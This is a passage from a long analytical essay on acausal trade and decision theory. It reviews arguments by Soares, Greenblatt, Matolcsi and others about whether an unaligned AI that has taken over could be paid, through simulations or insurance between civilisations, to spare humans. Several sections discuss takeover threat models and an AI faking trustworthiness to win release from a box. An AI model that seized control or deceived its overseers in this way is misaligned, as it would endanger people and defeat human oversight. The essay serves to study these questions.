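The payer's limit depends on d, which the actor's indifference does not determine. Expected utility theory ranks an agent's options and permits either of two that tie. What the agent then does depends on something outside its utility function. A program that takes the first option on its list will always paint or never paint, depending on the list's order. An agent that acts only when it has a reason to has a d of 0, as does one that breaks ties by doing what others would prefer, so the payer gets their abstention free. An agent that picks at random from ten finishes, one of which is green, has a d of 0.1. All these agents could have the same goals, yet the most that the payer should offer them ranges from nothing to 3 staples.

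Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives an everyday example in which indifference also leaves the outcome open. A farmer grows crops beside a railway whose engines throw out sparks. If the railway has to pay him the market price for whatever burns, he earns the same with or without a fire, so he is indifferent to fire. How much burns depends partly on how much he plants beside the line, and Coase expects him to plant more than he would without compensation. To predict the damage, one has to know the farmer's reasons for planting, which do not include fire.

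The payer in the paint example is in a similar position. It cannot predict whether the next batch will be green just from knowing that the actor wants only staples. It also needs to know how the actor chooses between options when its goals favor none of them, and this may be harder to infer from a distance than its goals. An agent's goals shape everything it does, whereas its way of breaking ties may be an accident of how it was built.

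### Indifference and weak preference

An agent that hardly cares about an action is in a very different bargaining position from one that does not care at all. Suppose painting is worth 0.01 staples to the actor. If the actor always chooses its best option, it will certainly paint without a deal, so d is 1 and the payer would give as much as 3 staples to stop it. If painting instead leaves the actor 0.01 staples worse off, perhaps because it uses up a little metal, the actor will never paint and the payer should give it nothing. If the actor is exactly indifferent, the most the payer would give can be anywhere from 0 to 3 staples, depending on how the actor breaks ties.

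A slight liking for green barely changes what the actor must receive. At a price of 1 staple, ignoring the resources spent on modelling, the actor needs the payer's responsiveness to be above 0.01 instead of above 0. But the same liking can raise the most the payer would give from nothing to 3 staples, because it determines what the actor would do without payment. An actor can therefore sell its abstention more easily if it has some small use for the action.

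Most examples in the literature involve preferences of this sort. Paul finds eating meat slightly more convenient. Nelson's AI does not care about people, but it wants the matter they are standing on. Matolcsi's AI, if it wants as many paperclips as possible, gives up a planet by leaving the humans alone. If q is its probability of being in one of his simulations, sparing them gains it an expected 10q planets and loses it an expected 1 − q, so it should spare them when q is above 1/11. He would still give 2 planets to an AI that left only some humans alive and free, and in that case q must be above 1/3. He expects better terms from an AI that wants only its own survival or the completion of a limited task, since it has little use for one more planet. Such an AI is nearly indifferent, though forgoing a real action may always involve some loss.

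### Paying a neighbour not to do harm

Coase's article is best known for analysing bargains like this between neighbours. A cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a farmer's land and eat his crops. One steer destroys a ton a year, two destroy 3 tons and three destroy 6, and a ton is worth $1. If the law does not make the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the farmer can pay him to keep fewer animals. Coase calculates that if there are three steers, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have one removed, $5 for two and $6 for all three. The cattle-raiser forgoes $3 by keeping the third steer, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than that after his other costs. An indifferent actor is like a cattle-raiser who makes no profit on his third steer and would give it up for a cent.

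Coase argues that the harm runs both ways, because protecting the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. When the actor is indifferent, protecting the payer hurts nobody, so this may be the easiest case for his reasoning.

The 3d limit also has a counterpart in Coase's farmer example. Four steers would destroy 10 tons, but a fence costing $9 a year would keep them out, so the farmer would pay at most $9 to be rid of cattle altogether. He would pay that much only if he expected a herd of four or more. If he expected three, he would pay at most $6. Coase argues that, if bargaining costs nothing, the farmer's belief affects how much money changes hands but not how many steers the cattle-raiser keeps. Similarly, if prediction were perfect and free, d would affect the price of the staples deal, but the batch would stay plain whatever d was. Once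 bargaining has a cost, the starting point can affect the outcome too. With the modelling costs and responsiveness given above, an actor that would paint one time in twenty is not worth paying, so it continues to paint that often.

The comparison fails on how a bargain is made and enforced. Coase writes that people making a deal in a market must find someone to deal with, tell them that they want to deal and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side is keeping to it. Acausal traders can find each other only by inference, and each must work out the terms alone. If the payer concludes that the fair price is 1 staple and the actor concludes that it is 2, neither will discover the mistake. There is no contract and no court to enforce one. Coase's farmer can count the steers every spring and stop paying if there are too many. In an acausal trade, the payer can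 rely only on its estimate of a, and the actor on its estimate of s.

Agents that share no legal system also have no law to fix the starting point for a trade. Coase holds that the parties cannot trade until they know whether the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage. Without a law to settle this, the starting point has to be the actor's default, which depends on how the actor itself makes choices. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to be paid more for reducing it. An actor that could raise its own d would have a similar incentive, which bears on whether its offer to abstain is really a threat.

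Some of these gaps would close if the two agents were going to meet. *"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) distinguishes deals whose parties later come into contact from deals whose parties never do. A payer that expected to visit the actor's warehouse could hold back its staples until it had seen the batch. The payer in the paint example has to make the staples without ever finding out the batch's colour.

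## The case that such payments buy very little

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks payments of this kind would gain humanity almost nothing. In 2022, with Yudkowsky's help, he wrote an argument about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is indifferent to people. FDT agents are not generous on principle, so such an AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies only if doing so brought it more paperclips than taking everything. Someone would have to provide those paperclips in return, and Soares doubts that anyone could offer enough.

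### What sparing people uses up

Soares's AI, like Nelson's, wants the matter Earth is made of, so leaving Earth alone would lose it a planet's worth of paperclips. It is therefore not indifferent, and an agent that can turn any matter into what it wants rarely will be. This means Soares does not contradict the claim that an exactly indifferent agent would abstain for any payment at all. But his AI would certainly use Earth's matter if it were not paid, so a payment that got it to abstain would change the outcome.

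Much of Soares's argument is about whether humans could obtain half of the reachable universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is far more than anyone needs. He thinks it somewhat likely that an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Soares agrees that a star system, which he takes to be 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe's resources, is easier to get than half the universe. But he argues that the AI would still want something in return, because it could make a great many paperclips from a star system.

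Sparing people might lose an AI more through delay than through the matter it gives up. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi points out that the fastest way to start colonising space may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that spared people would therefore start more slowly. He cites a calculation by Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach for ever, about 1 part in 5 billion of what is reachable. Rival alien civilisations could increase the loss. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have reached Earth already. On that assumption, a year's delay would lose the AI at most 1 part in 100 million.

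Matolcsi thinks the delay might be short, because a sensible AI would want to think a lot before it launched anything and could build its factories on Mars. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was less hopeful in comments on Matolcsi's post. He said somebody might build a second hostile AI while people are alive and the first AI is holding back. He would expect the AI to scan some brains quickly and perhaps revive humanity a few years later.

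### Whether the payment depends on the AI's choice

Suppose some people have locked the paperclip-making AI in a box and offer to release it if it will later hand over half of the universe. Release is worth a lot to the AI, so they seem to have strong bargaining power. Soares replies that release counts as their side of a trade only if it depends on what this AI would do afterward.

Let a be the chance that they release the AI if it would keep the bargain, b the chance that they release it if it would not, and f the share it has promised them. Keeping the bargain brings the AI more paperclips when

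a(1 − f) > b.

An AI that offers people half the universe in return for its release gains from being trustworthy only if they are more than twice as likely to release it when it would keep its word as when it wouldn't. Soares imagines people who can't follow the AI's workings. They guess that there is a 50% chance it will share, which would give them a quarter of the universe on average, and they release it because they don't expect better odds from the next AI. They would release a treacherous AI on the same reasoning, so they are equally likely to release it either way, and the AI keeps everything.

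When f is tiny, a tiny difference between a and b is enough. For a star system, people would seem to need only be very slightly better than chance at telling whether the AI would keep its word. Soares thinks the AI could become certain enough that they were not. He compares the evidence required to about 75 independent coin tosses, though a chance of 10⁻²⁴ corresponds to nearly 80. (Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each holds 100 billion stars, a star's share is closer to 10⁻²¹, and 70 tosses would be enough.) The correction makes little difference to the argument. An AI prepared to spend a star's worth of resources studying how people think could look back at the decision and see that they had been checking the wrong thing.

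Soares holds the AI's code fixed and asks whether the decision to release it depended on what it would later do. People may well be more likely to approve trustworthy AIs than untrustworthy ones, but that compares different AIs. He also expects an AI to have a strong incentive to seem trustworthy whether or not it is. He thinks anyone who could tell the difference would understand minds well enough to build an AI that treated people well without being paid.

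The payers would also have to specify what they want in return in terms the AI could act on. Soares regards this as nearly as hard as giving an AI good goals. Matolcsi disagrees because he asks only that people be left alive and free on Earth. He says that working out what would satisfy the payers is an ordinary prediction problem of the sort an AI is good at.

Soares's demand is hardest to meet for payers who have only present-day skills for judging an AI. Matolcsi has in mind payers who are descended from people who survived and who have superintelligent help. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, James Faville makes the similar point that the trader would be an AI acting for humanity in the worlds where things went well, rather than present-day humanity itself. Such a trader might read the other AI's choices accurately.

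The other AI also has to predict the payers, and may have to do so early. Greenblatt acknowledges that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be very good at prediction. If the later payers know that the AI's early choices didn't depend on whether they would pay, they have no reason to pay for those choices. He suggests that a well-specified binding commitment by humanity might help, though other civilisations would have to make similar commitments.

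### One universe against 0.51

Soares also considers a proposal like Nelson's, in which people promise to run many copies of the AI in the future and reward the copies that share. But in this version, the reward comes from the half of the universe that the AI has given the people. If the AI takes everything, it gets 1 universe-share, meaning everything reachable from Earth. If it shares and they return 1% of the universe as a reward, it gets 0.51. So it takes everything, and no copy ever runs.

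Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one avoids this problem because the people making it live in worlds where humans kept control, so they have resources to trade. Greenblatt gives a version with larger figures that also makes up for what the AI loses through delay. In two worlds of equal weight, the AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of the universe it controls and receives a millionth of the other, ending up with at least 1.00000099 universes instead of 1. Soares at first criticized Matolcsi's proposal because he read it as asking the AI to surrender the universe it controls. He later withdrew that criticism and accepted that the smaller deal could be worthwhile for the AI.

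He still thinks the copies are pointless. Suppose people keep control in only one world in a billion, and run a trillion simulations there. Copies of the AI then outnumber originals by a thousand to one, so the AI would conclude that it was probably in a simulation. But an AI that wants paperclips to exist has no reason to base its decision on that probability. It can have nearly all of the other 999,999,999 worlds by seizing whatever resources it finds, and the simulators can offer at most the one world they hold.

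Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, adds that a victorious AI could also run simulations in which AIs that ignored people did well. It would have far more resources for this than the few surviving humans. He expects the outcome to follow ordinary bargaining theory. If Alice would win a fight over a pie with probability 1 − p, Bob may settle for a share of about p, and neither can improve on that by simulating the other.

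Matolcsi mostly accepts this for an AI that maximises expected utility and reasons according to UDT. He keeps the simulations because the first AI to take over might reason differently, and because simulating an AI may turn out to be the only reliable way to predict it. The simulations add little to the total given away, since giving ten planets for each of a million simulations takes no more planets than giving ten million for a single one.

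He has a separate scheme for an AI that cares only about its own survival. If the simulated AI hands power to a successor that shares human values, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it merely leaves people alone, they give it a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harms them unnecessarily, at most a 25% chance. Greenblatt thinks this asks for too much, because other simulators could influence the same AI in the same way and would compete by offering it more for its help.

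For an updateless AI, payment through simulations is a transfer of planets from one set of worlds to another. Suppose that the worlds where people win have a total weight of w and those where the AI wins have a total weight of v. If the payers give up y planets in each of their worlds and the AI gives up c in each of its own, the AI's gain is

wy − vc.

If the payers also value every planet equally, their gain is vc − wy, and the two gains add up to zero. Running the simulations makes the sum negative because it uses up some of the payers' matter, especially if they have to use real planets, as Matolcsi would if computer simulations weren't convincing enough. Oesterheld's queen and king, with their equal steel, couldn't trade for the same reason.

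The deal therefore depends on payers like Matolcsi, who do not value every planet equally. Habryka sees such trade as a way to spread the benefits of success over more worlds. It can't increase the total share of the universe that humanity controls, so someone who thinks success is very unlikely should not draw much hope from it.

### How many worlds could pay

The worlds in question are usually branches of history in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, and the branch's weight corresponds to the outcome's probability. Branches that have separated can't affect each other in practice, so any deal between them has to be acausal. An early reply to Soares was that unless controlling AI is close to impossible, the branches where people succeed should have a weight comparable to those where they fail.

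Soares answered that believing humanity has a 20% chance of success does not mean it succeeds in 20% of branches. People might be unsure whether a problem is easy or hopeless, even though nearly all branches turn out the same way. If success would require 75 quantum events with even odds to all go differently, the successful branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵. He said the survivors would then struggle to buy the losers a single star, even if they spent all their matter.

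Greenblatt objected by supposing that Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 1 in 10 billion. Soares's birth probably depended on some small quantum accident, so a single accident can shift the odds by about 10⁻¹⁰, far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that if the outcome were as fixed as Soares suggested, Soares would do more good by paying for mosquito nets than by working on AI safety.

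Soares replied that it makes sense to work for an outcome that is already determined if one doesn't know which way. He thinks the weight depends heavily on the starting date. Starting fifty years ago, 75 quantum events could easily have been enough, because different people would have been born. He guessed that it would take more starting from 2024 in the doomed worlds, though he had not thought about it in detail. He thinks people who can already see the catastrophe happening have no realistic chance.

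The date of the split also affects who would pay. Branches that split off recently contain the same people, who have a personal reason to save their other selves, but most of those branches have failed too. Branches that split off long ago are more likely to have survived, but their inhabitants are strangers to us and have far more failed civilisations to consider. Matolcsi would count any civilisation similar enough to ours for somebody in it to think of the same plan, even if it separated from ours 200 years ago.

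We can use the figures above to calculate how common successful worlds would have to be. The payers' total payment, wy, must exceed the AI's total loss, vc, where y and c are now shares of a universe.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its universe | Successful worlds needed if they pay everything | Successful worlds needed if they pay a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system, on Soares's figure | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
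| A year's delay, without alien rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| A year's delay, with alien rivals | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100 |

If 1 world in 10 billion succeeds, the survivors can easily pay for a star system, but everything they own would not cover a year's delay. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both acknowledge that such odds would make trade difficult. So the argument over 2⁻⁷⁵ matters less than it might seem. If sparing people slows the AI by a year and payers will give up only a millionth of their resources, success has to be fairly common for the trade to work, and nobody has a good way to estimate how common it is.

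### Insurance between civilisations

The payers could also be aliens. Greenblatt imagines three planets whose inhabitants each think they have a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others. All of them would give a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If every planet that keeps control pays the AIs on the planets that lose it to spare the inhabitants, people die only if all three planets lose control. Each population's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

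He then applies the idea more widely. If evolved life controls 1% of all worlds by weight and uses a millionth of its resources to rescue others, it can offer 1 part in 100 million. That is about fifty times the loss from a year's delay without alien rivals, but it only just matches the higher estimate of the loss.

Soares doubts that the failures would be independent. If the problem is beyond all three civilisations, they fail together and the insurance is worthless. He also expects competent civilisations to notice that they are competent and leave the pool. Similarly, people do not share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge tumour, although they might give to him out of charity.

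Greenblatt's answer relies on updatelessness. All the civilisations would have agreed to the deal before they knew which of them were competent, much as Dai's agent would have agreed to hand over $100 before the coin was tossed. Soares accepts that an agent can have reason to pay in such cases, but distrusts an offer that becomes void if the other party thinks about it too hard. Competent civilisations could probably find better insurance by thinking a little longer.

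Greenblatt thinks total failure is very unlikely even if the problem is hard. Among civilisations that now look about as capable as ours, he expects more than 1 in 1,000 to keep control even in the worst tenth of cases. If each AI lost 1 part in 100 million of its resources, those few civilisations could compensate the AIs in all the others with about a hundred-thousandth of their own resources. Faville guesses that there is a 30% chance that some form of insurance would save humanity to a substantial extent, if nothing that used fewer resources did.

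### Why payers might spend their resources elsewhere

Even agents with enough resources to make the deal might prefer to use them another way. Soares argues that they will create what they want wherever that takes the fewest resources. Flourishing civilisations are easiest to create in a universe that friendly minds already control, and paperclips are easiest to make where a paperclip-making AI is already at work. A deal to save people on Earth does the opposite, because the friendly minds have to fill part of their universe with paperclips so that the AI will keep part of its own free of them. Habryka raised a similar doubt about his own preferences, since it might be easier to recreate Earth in a world that people control than to bargain for the original.

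A total utilitarian would refuse the deal anyway. But a person who wants particular friends and their children to live would not get that from a new population elsewhere, and Matolcsi thinks a small minority of such people would be enough. If today's population divided the reachable universe equally, 80 people would own about a hundred-millionth of it, which is his upper limit for the loss from a year's delay. More than 80 would have to contribute if success were less common than failure, or if the AI were to profit.

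Sparing humans also competes with many other causes. Soares asks why distant benefactors should spend their paperclips on it when they could have giant gold obelisks. Whatever little concern exists among them must be divided among a huge number of goals, some of which may conflict with human survival.

The payers also have to decide which AI to pay, since one failed world might contain a paperclip maximiser and another an AI devoted to obelisks. A commenter called quetzal_rainbow supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe such an AI's goal, which allows about 10³⁰ possible goals (the comment gives 10³³). Paying ten planets for each goal would take about ten times all the matter in the observable universe, using the commenter's figures for the mass of the Earth and the universe.

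Matolcsi replies that each civilisation can use a quantum device to pick one goal at random, instead of paying for every goal, so that AIs with different goals receive payment in different branches. An AI with a rare goal then receives payment in few branches, but it also wins in few branches. These two effects cancel out if the civilisations pick each goal about as often as real AIs have it.

Soares thought this last condition would fail. Distant payers can imagine countless plausible AIs that never existed, and every planet they spend on those does nothing for a real one. He and Matolcsi argued about this at length, then agreed to let judges settle it for $100. While they were drafting the terms, Soares changed his mind. The offer gives an AI a reason to cooperate as long as it can't tell whether it is real or made up by the payers. Matolcsi gave the example of two AIs, one that wants paperclips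 and one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is in a simulation, where giving up a planet earns ten. Both should give up the planet, although the simulated AI is nothing like the real one. Soares conceded that payers who acted from obligation were not as negligible as he had claimed. Another commenter, dxu, remained unpersuaded.

Wei Dai doubts that the payers would still have a motive to pay once the danger has passed. Matolcsi promised to pay for the simulations himself if he lived to see a good future, but Dai doesn't see how a promise made now could bind anyone then. He compares it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi thought a rich man might well spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys to honour such a promise. Dai answered that a rich man gets little from his last dollar, whereas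 future people who want as much value as possible would have a good use for every planet.

The AI has to predict what those future people will want, so a promise helps only if it is evidence of their future wishes. Uncertainty alone need not end the deal. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that they will hand over ten planets, the offer is worth five planets to it, more than the one it gives up. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, advised against firm commitments because he thinks acausal trade may be dangerous. He would promise only to consider the plan carefully when the time comes. Matolcsi came to agree that nobody should promise anything very specific yet.

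### Where the two sides agree

By the end of the exchange, Soares, Greenblatt and Matolcsi agreed on several points. None expects an AI to spare people out of fellow feeling between FDT agents, or thinks a payment from elsewhere could buy back half a universe. They agree that the AI should accept if the payment, weighted by how common the payers are, exceeds what it gives up. Soares compares the AI's loss with 1/(X × Y), where people survive in 1 world out of X and offer a fraction 1/Y of what they own.

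Soares also accepts that someone might pay for humans after an AI has destroyed their civilisation. He expects the most likely buyers to be aliens who meet the AI in its own universe and could trade with it directly, without acausal trade. They might want the stored contents of human brains, for reasons that he thinks people might find strange or unwelcome. He is therefore content to say that such an AI would kill everyone, with a caveat about exotic rescues. Matolcsi thinks the chance of payment is high enough to make such a confident prediction wrong, though he also expects that a takeover could kill a great many people before any deal protected the rest.

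## The case that the agents' choices do not depend on each other

Soares, Greenblatt and Matolcsi disagree about how much a distant payment could buy, but all three accept that an agent can have reason to act to get one. Causal decision theorists deny this, so they would say the payer in the paint example has no reason to pay any amount.

Nothing the payer does affects whether the actor paints its batch. Making 2 staples leaves the payer 2 paperclips worse off either way. A friend who could see into the actor's warehouse would tell the payer to keep its metal whatever colour the staples were, and the payer can work this out without the friend.

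The deal fails even if the actor is exactly indifferent, since a payer who reasons causally makes no staples.

Schwarz defends the causal view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the twin dilemma, police arrest Twinky and her clone. Each gets 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess, even though each prisoner serves four years less when both stay silent than when both confess.

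Yudkowsky and Soares treat that kind of difference as evidence for FDT. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, meaning one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in it. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on the box's contents, which the agent doesn't control. He prefers to judge a theory by how well it does in the decision an agent actually faces, however the agent came to face it, but admits that he can't prove this is the right test. The LessWrong post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, which favours cooperating with similar opponents, also accepts that each theory is correct by its own standard and that there is no objective measure of performance.

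One of Schwarz's cases is close to acausal trade. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. His father's decision is in the past, just as the actor's is out of reach, so the man would accept a certain loss for the sake of something he can't alter.

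Schwarz also thinks there is a simpler way to design agents that cooperate. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she can stay silent without any new decision theory. On his figures, their combined sentence is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise, so her silence can shorten it but never lengthen it. The equivalent in the paint example is an actor that cares slightly about other agents' paperclips. It would leave the batch plain without getting anything in return, so there would be no trade.

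The causal objection applies to EDT as much as to FDT, since under either theory it can be rational for an agent to give up paperclips for a benefit it doesn't cause.

### Supposing that a computation came out differently

Anyone who rejects the causal view still has to explain how the choices depend on each other. FDT's inventors admit they have no general method for working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output, and Schwarz doubts that the usual ways of reasoning from suppositions can provide one.

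Mathematicians often refute a claim by supposing it is true and deriving a contradiction, as in the proof that there is no largest prime. If the payer reasons in this way, it can derive anything from its false supposition. It can conclude that if its procedure had output "make the staples", the actor would have abstained, or equally that the actor would have painted.

The payer's probabilities also become incoherent. It is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which imply that its procedure doesn't give the supposed output. If it is also certain, for the sake of argument, that the procedure does give that output, it breaks the laws of probability, and it is unclear what an expected utility calculated from those probabilities would mean.

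Schwarz also asks whether a payer that supposes its procedure gave a different answer about this deal should also suppose different answers about other deals. If so, FDT might recommend paying in this deal because of the advantages of acting differently in others. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that the laws of nature rely on mathematics. The closest world he imagines where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 has no atoms or electrons, and nothing in it has any value.

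In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that FDT can solve this problem, although he is a causal decision theorist. He first argues that most agents don't need the impossible supposition. A particular function could not have had a different output, but an agent could have run a different function, just as the number eight could not have been nine but the number of planets could have been. An agent that isn't sure which function it runs can suppose that its procedure, whatever it is, recommends paying. The impossible supposition arises only for an agent that is certain of its own procedure, as an AI with access to its source code might be.

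This helps with Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has some reliable indication of how the agent decides and would have made a different forecast if the agent had run a different procedure. But it doesn't seem to help distant traders, who have never examined each other. If the payer had run a different procedure, the actor would still have modelled the kind of payer it expected to exist. For the actor's model to change too, the payer has to return to the impossible supposition that the function itself has a different output wherever anything computes it.

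Kocurek also points out that philosophers already have several accounts of impossible suppositions. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours. Others put mathematical facts into causal models. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent means by its words, which lets the theorist describing the agent keep the agent's probabilities coherent. But he has no general rule for deciding which changes of meaning are reasonable. He suggests that AI systems might learn from experience which assumptions work best in typical situations. Acausal traders couldn't check what they learned against their own deals, because they never find out how those deals turned out.

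*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes FDT from the other theories by drawing a decision problem as a network of arrows, with a separate node for the rule that produces each decision. It describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses the rule instead of the act, in a network whose arrows can stand for logical as well as physical consequences. In the twin dilemma, twins who choose rules cooperate only if the arrows are logical. If the arrows are physical, changing one twin's rule does not change the other's, so both defect.

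It is hard to find out which logical facts depend on which. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal theorist could in principle learn what she needs from a randomised trial, and an evidential theorist could learn what she needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. Nobody can say how an FDT agent would learn what it needs, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues think an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it requires only correlations.

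### Different goals make different computations

Even a complete theory of impossible suppositions might establish dependence only between the choices of copies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence between implementations of the same mathematical function. Traders with opposed values may both use FDT, but each applies it to its own utility function, beliefs and options. Similarly, if one distant calculator is adding 6288 and 1048 while another is dividing 507 by 13, there is no obvious reason to think that if the first answer were different, the second would be too.

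*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes such a case, in which humans care about saving lives and a machine cares only about paperclips. If both defect, 2 billion people live and the machine gets 20 paperclips. If only the humans defect, 4 billion live and it gets 10. If only the machine defects, 1 billion live and it gets 40. If the humans' calculation and the machine's are similar enough for cooperation in one to bring cooperation in the other, both have reason to cooperate. But one could just as easily assume that they are too different for that, in which case each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. FDT has no agreed way to decide between these assumptions.

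Agents with the same goals can have this problem too. No real agent carries out an ideal decision theory exactly. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that two agents will probably approximate it with different shortcuts and different amounts of computing power, and so run different algorithms. When an FDT agent considers what would happen if its own algorithm gave a different output, it has no reason to suppose that the other agent's output would change too, so it defects. Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a twin running a close approximation would make the same choice, but according to the post, they do not explain why a close approximation should be enough.

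The post also considers a repair, in which each agent imagines that it is the ideal theory and that the other is copying it. Each would then expect its own cooperation to bring about the other's. But an agent that expects the other to cooperate for this reason can do better by defecting. Both agents can see this, so both defect.

A commenter replied that the post gives too much weight to the rules for drawing these networks. People add logical nodes to a causal model because the nodes help it predict what happens when they choose. Agents who care about different things may draw the nodes differently, so two slightly different programs can share a node if treating them as one gives good predictions. This reply is sensible for agents that can test their models, but it helps the payer less, because the payer has no record of earlier deals to show whether it should share a node with the actor.

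### Choosing for both roles

A related objection is that FDT doesn't endorse itself in asymmetric games. Suppose someone copies an agent and puts the two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, one as the guard and the other as the inmate. Each learns its role. The inmate might get 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The guard's corresponding payoffs are each 1 higher, so it would get 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone.

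If FDT chooses single acts, the guard asks what would happen if FDT gave a different output for an agent that has learned it is the guard. The inmate's choice is the output for a different observation, so the guard holds it fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects. Before the copying, the agent would have preferred both copies to cooperate, so it would not have chosen to become an FDT agent of this kind.

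Defenders reply that the agent should choose a policy for both roles at once, as the revised version of UDT does and as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. With these payoffs, the agent about to split compares four policies.

| Policy | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either role | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Defect in either role | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect only as guard | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
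| Defect only as inmate | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

It chooses to cooperate in either role, which answers the objection for copies but doesn't work as easily for Clippy and Stapley. By Clippy's standard, the best policy is for Clippy to defect and Stapley to cooperate, which gives 11 paperclips. By Stapley's standard, the best is the reverse. Mutual cooperation, which gives 10 of each item, comes second by both standards, so there is no single ranking by which both agents would choose it.

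Clippy and Stapley could agree if each chose as though it didn't yet know which of the two it would be. If paperclips and staples counted equally, mutual cooperation would give an average of 10, compared with 5.5 if only one cooperated. But Clippy has always known that it wants paperclips, and it needs a reason to ignore that. It also needs an exchange rate between the two goals. If a paperclip counted for more than ten staples, the best joint policy would have Stapley cooperate and Clippy defect. The agents' utility functions don't fix this rate, because multiplying all the numbers in one of them by ten leaves that agent's preferences unchanged.

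### Tracking a choice without sharing its procedure

Defenders also argue that the traders need not resemble each other, because an actor that wants only staples can still predict what a payer that wants paperclips would do. If the actor runs the payer's decision procedure on the payer's goals and beliefs, the payer and the actor's model perform the same computation. The payer can then treat the prediction as depending on its choice, even though the actor reaches its own decision in a completely different way. Such cooperation has been proved possible for programs that can read each other's code.

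However, the argument requires the predictor to run something like the agent's procedure. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without this. For example, Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English both, and the predictor might only check where people come from. An agent following FDT would then treat the link as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

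Some defenders of FDT accept the result. If the million is a reward for being Scottish, leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't make anyone Scottish, so an agent may as well take it. This seems right, but it makes acausal trade harder. Armstrong stressed that distant agents know each other mostly through statistics. An agent that knows only that agents who want paperclips usually cooperate is like the predictor who checks nationality, so an FDT agent has no reason to cooperate with it.

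An EDT payer may have no reason to pay either. A Scot who already knows he is Scottish learns nothing about his nationality from taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The payer also already knows that it wants paperclips, so its choice gives it no new evidence about an actor that looks only at the payer's goals. For the payer to have a reason to pay, the actor has to track something about the payer's decision that the payer doesn't yet know.

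MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. In his example, a physical process, like the lesion, both influences people's choices and determines whether the box is full. If the process gradually becomes more like an agent making predictions, at some point a tiny change will switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders answer that any theory that picks the best option behaves this way, just as a tiny change in price can make someone switch hotels. For a trader, the amount worth giving would fall gradually as the other side's model became cruder. But nobody has a formula for how much dependence a crude model preserves.

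### When two processes compute the same function

MacAskill goes further and argues that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator is computing something different. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it is doing the same sums in another notation. The physical facts are the same in either case, so the answer depends on how people interpret the display.

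Traders with different options face this problem directly. The payer chooses whether to make staples, and the actor chooses whether to leave a batch plain. Making staples and leaving the batch plain count as the same output only if both mean "keep my side of the deal". Under another reading, making staples corresponds to painting the batch green. To choose the first reading, the traders have to know what the deal is, and each must work that out separately.

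MacAskill adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, one process can run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, then supposing that the procedure had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

Defenders agree that a good account of computation should rule this out. Some of them think we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. They also compare suppositions about computations to probabilities: reasonable people can assign different probabilities without making probability theory useless. The comparison seems less reassuring for trade than for a single agent's choice, because each trader has to predict which interpretation the other will use.

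### Relying on correlation instead

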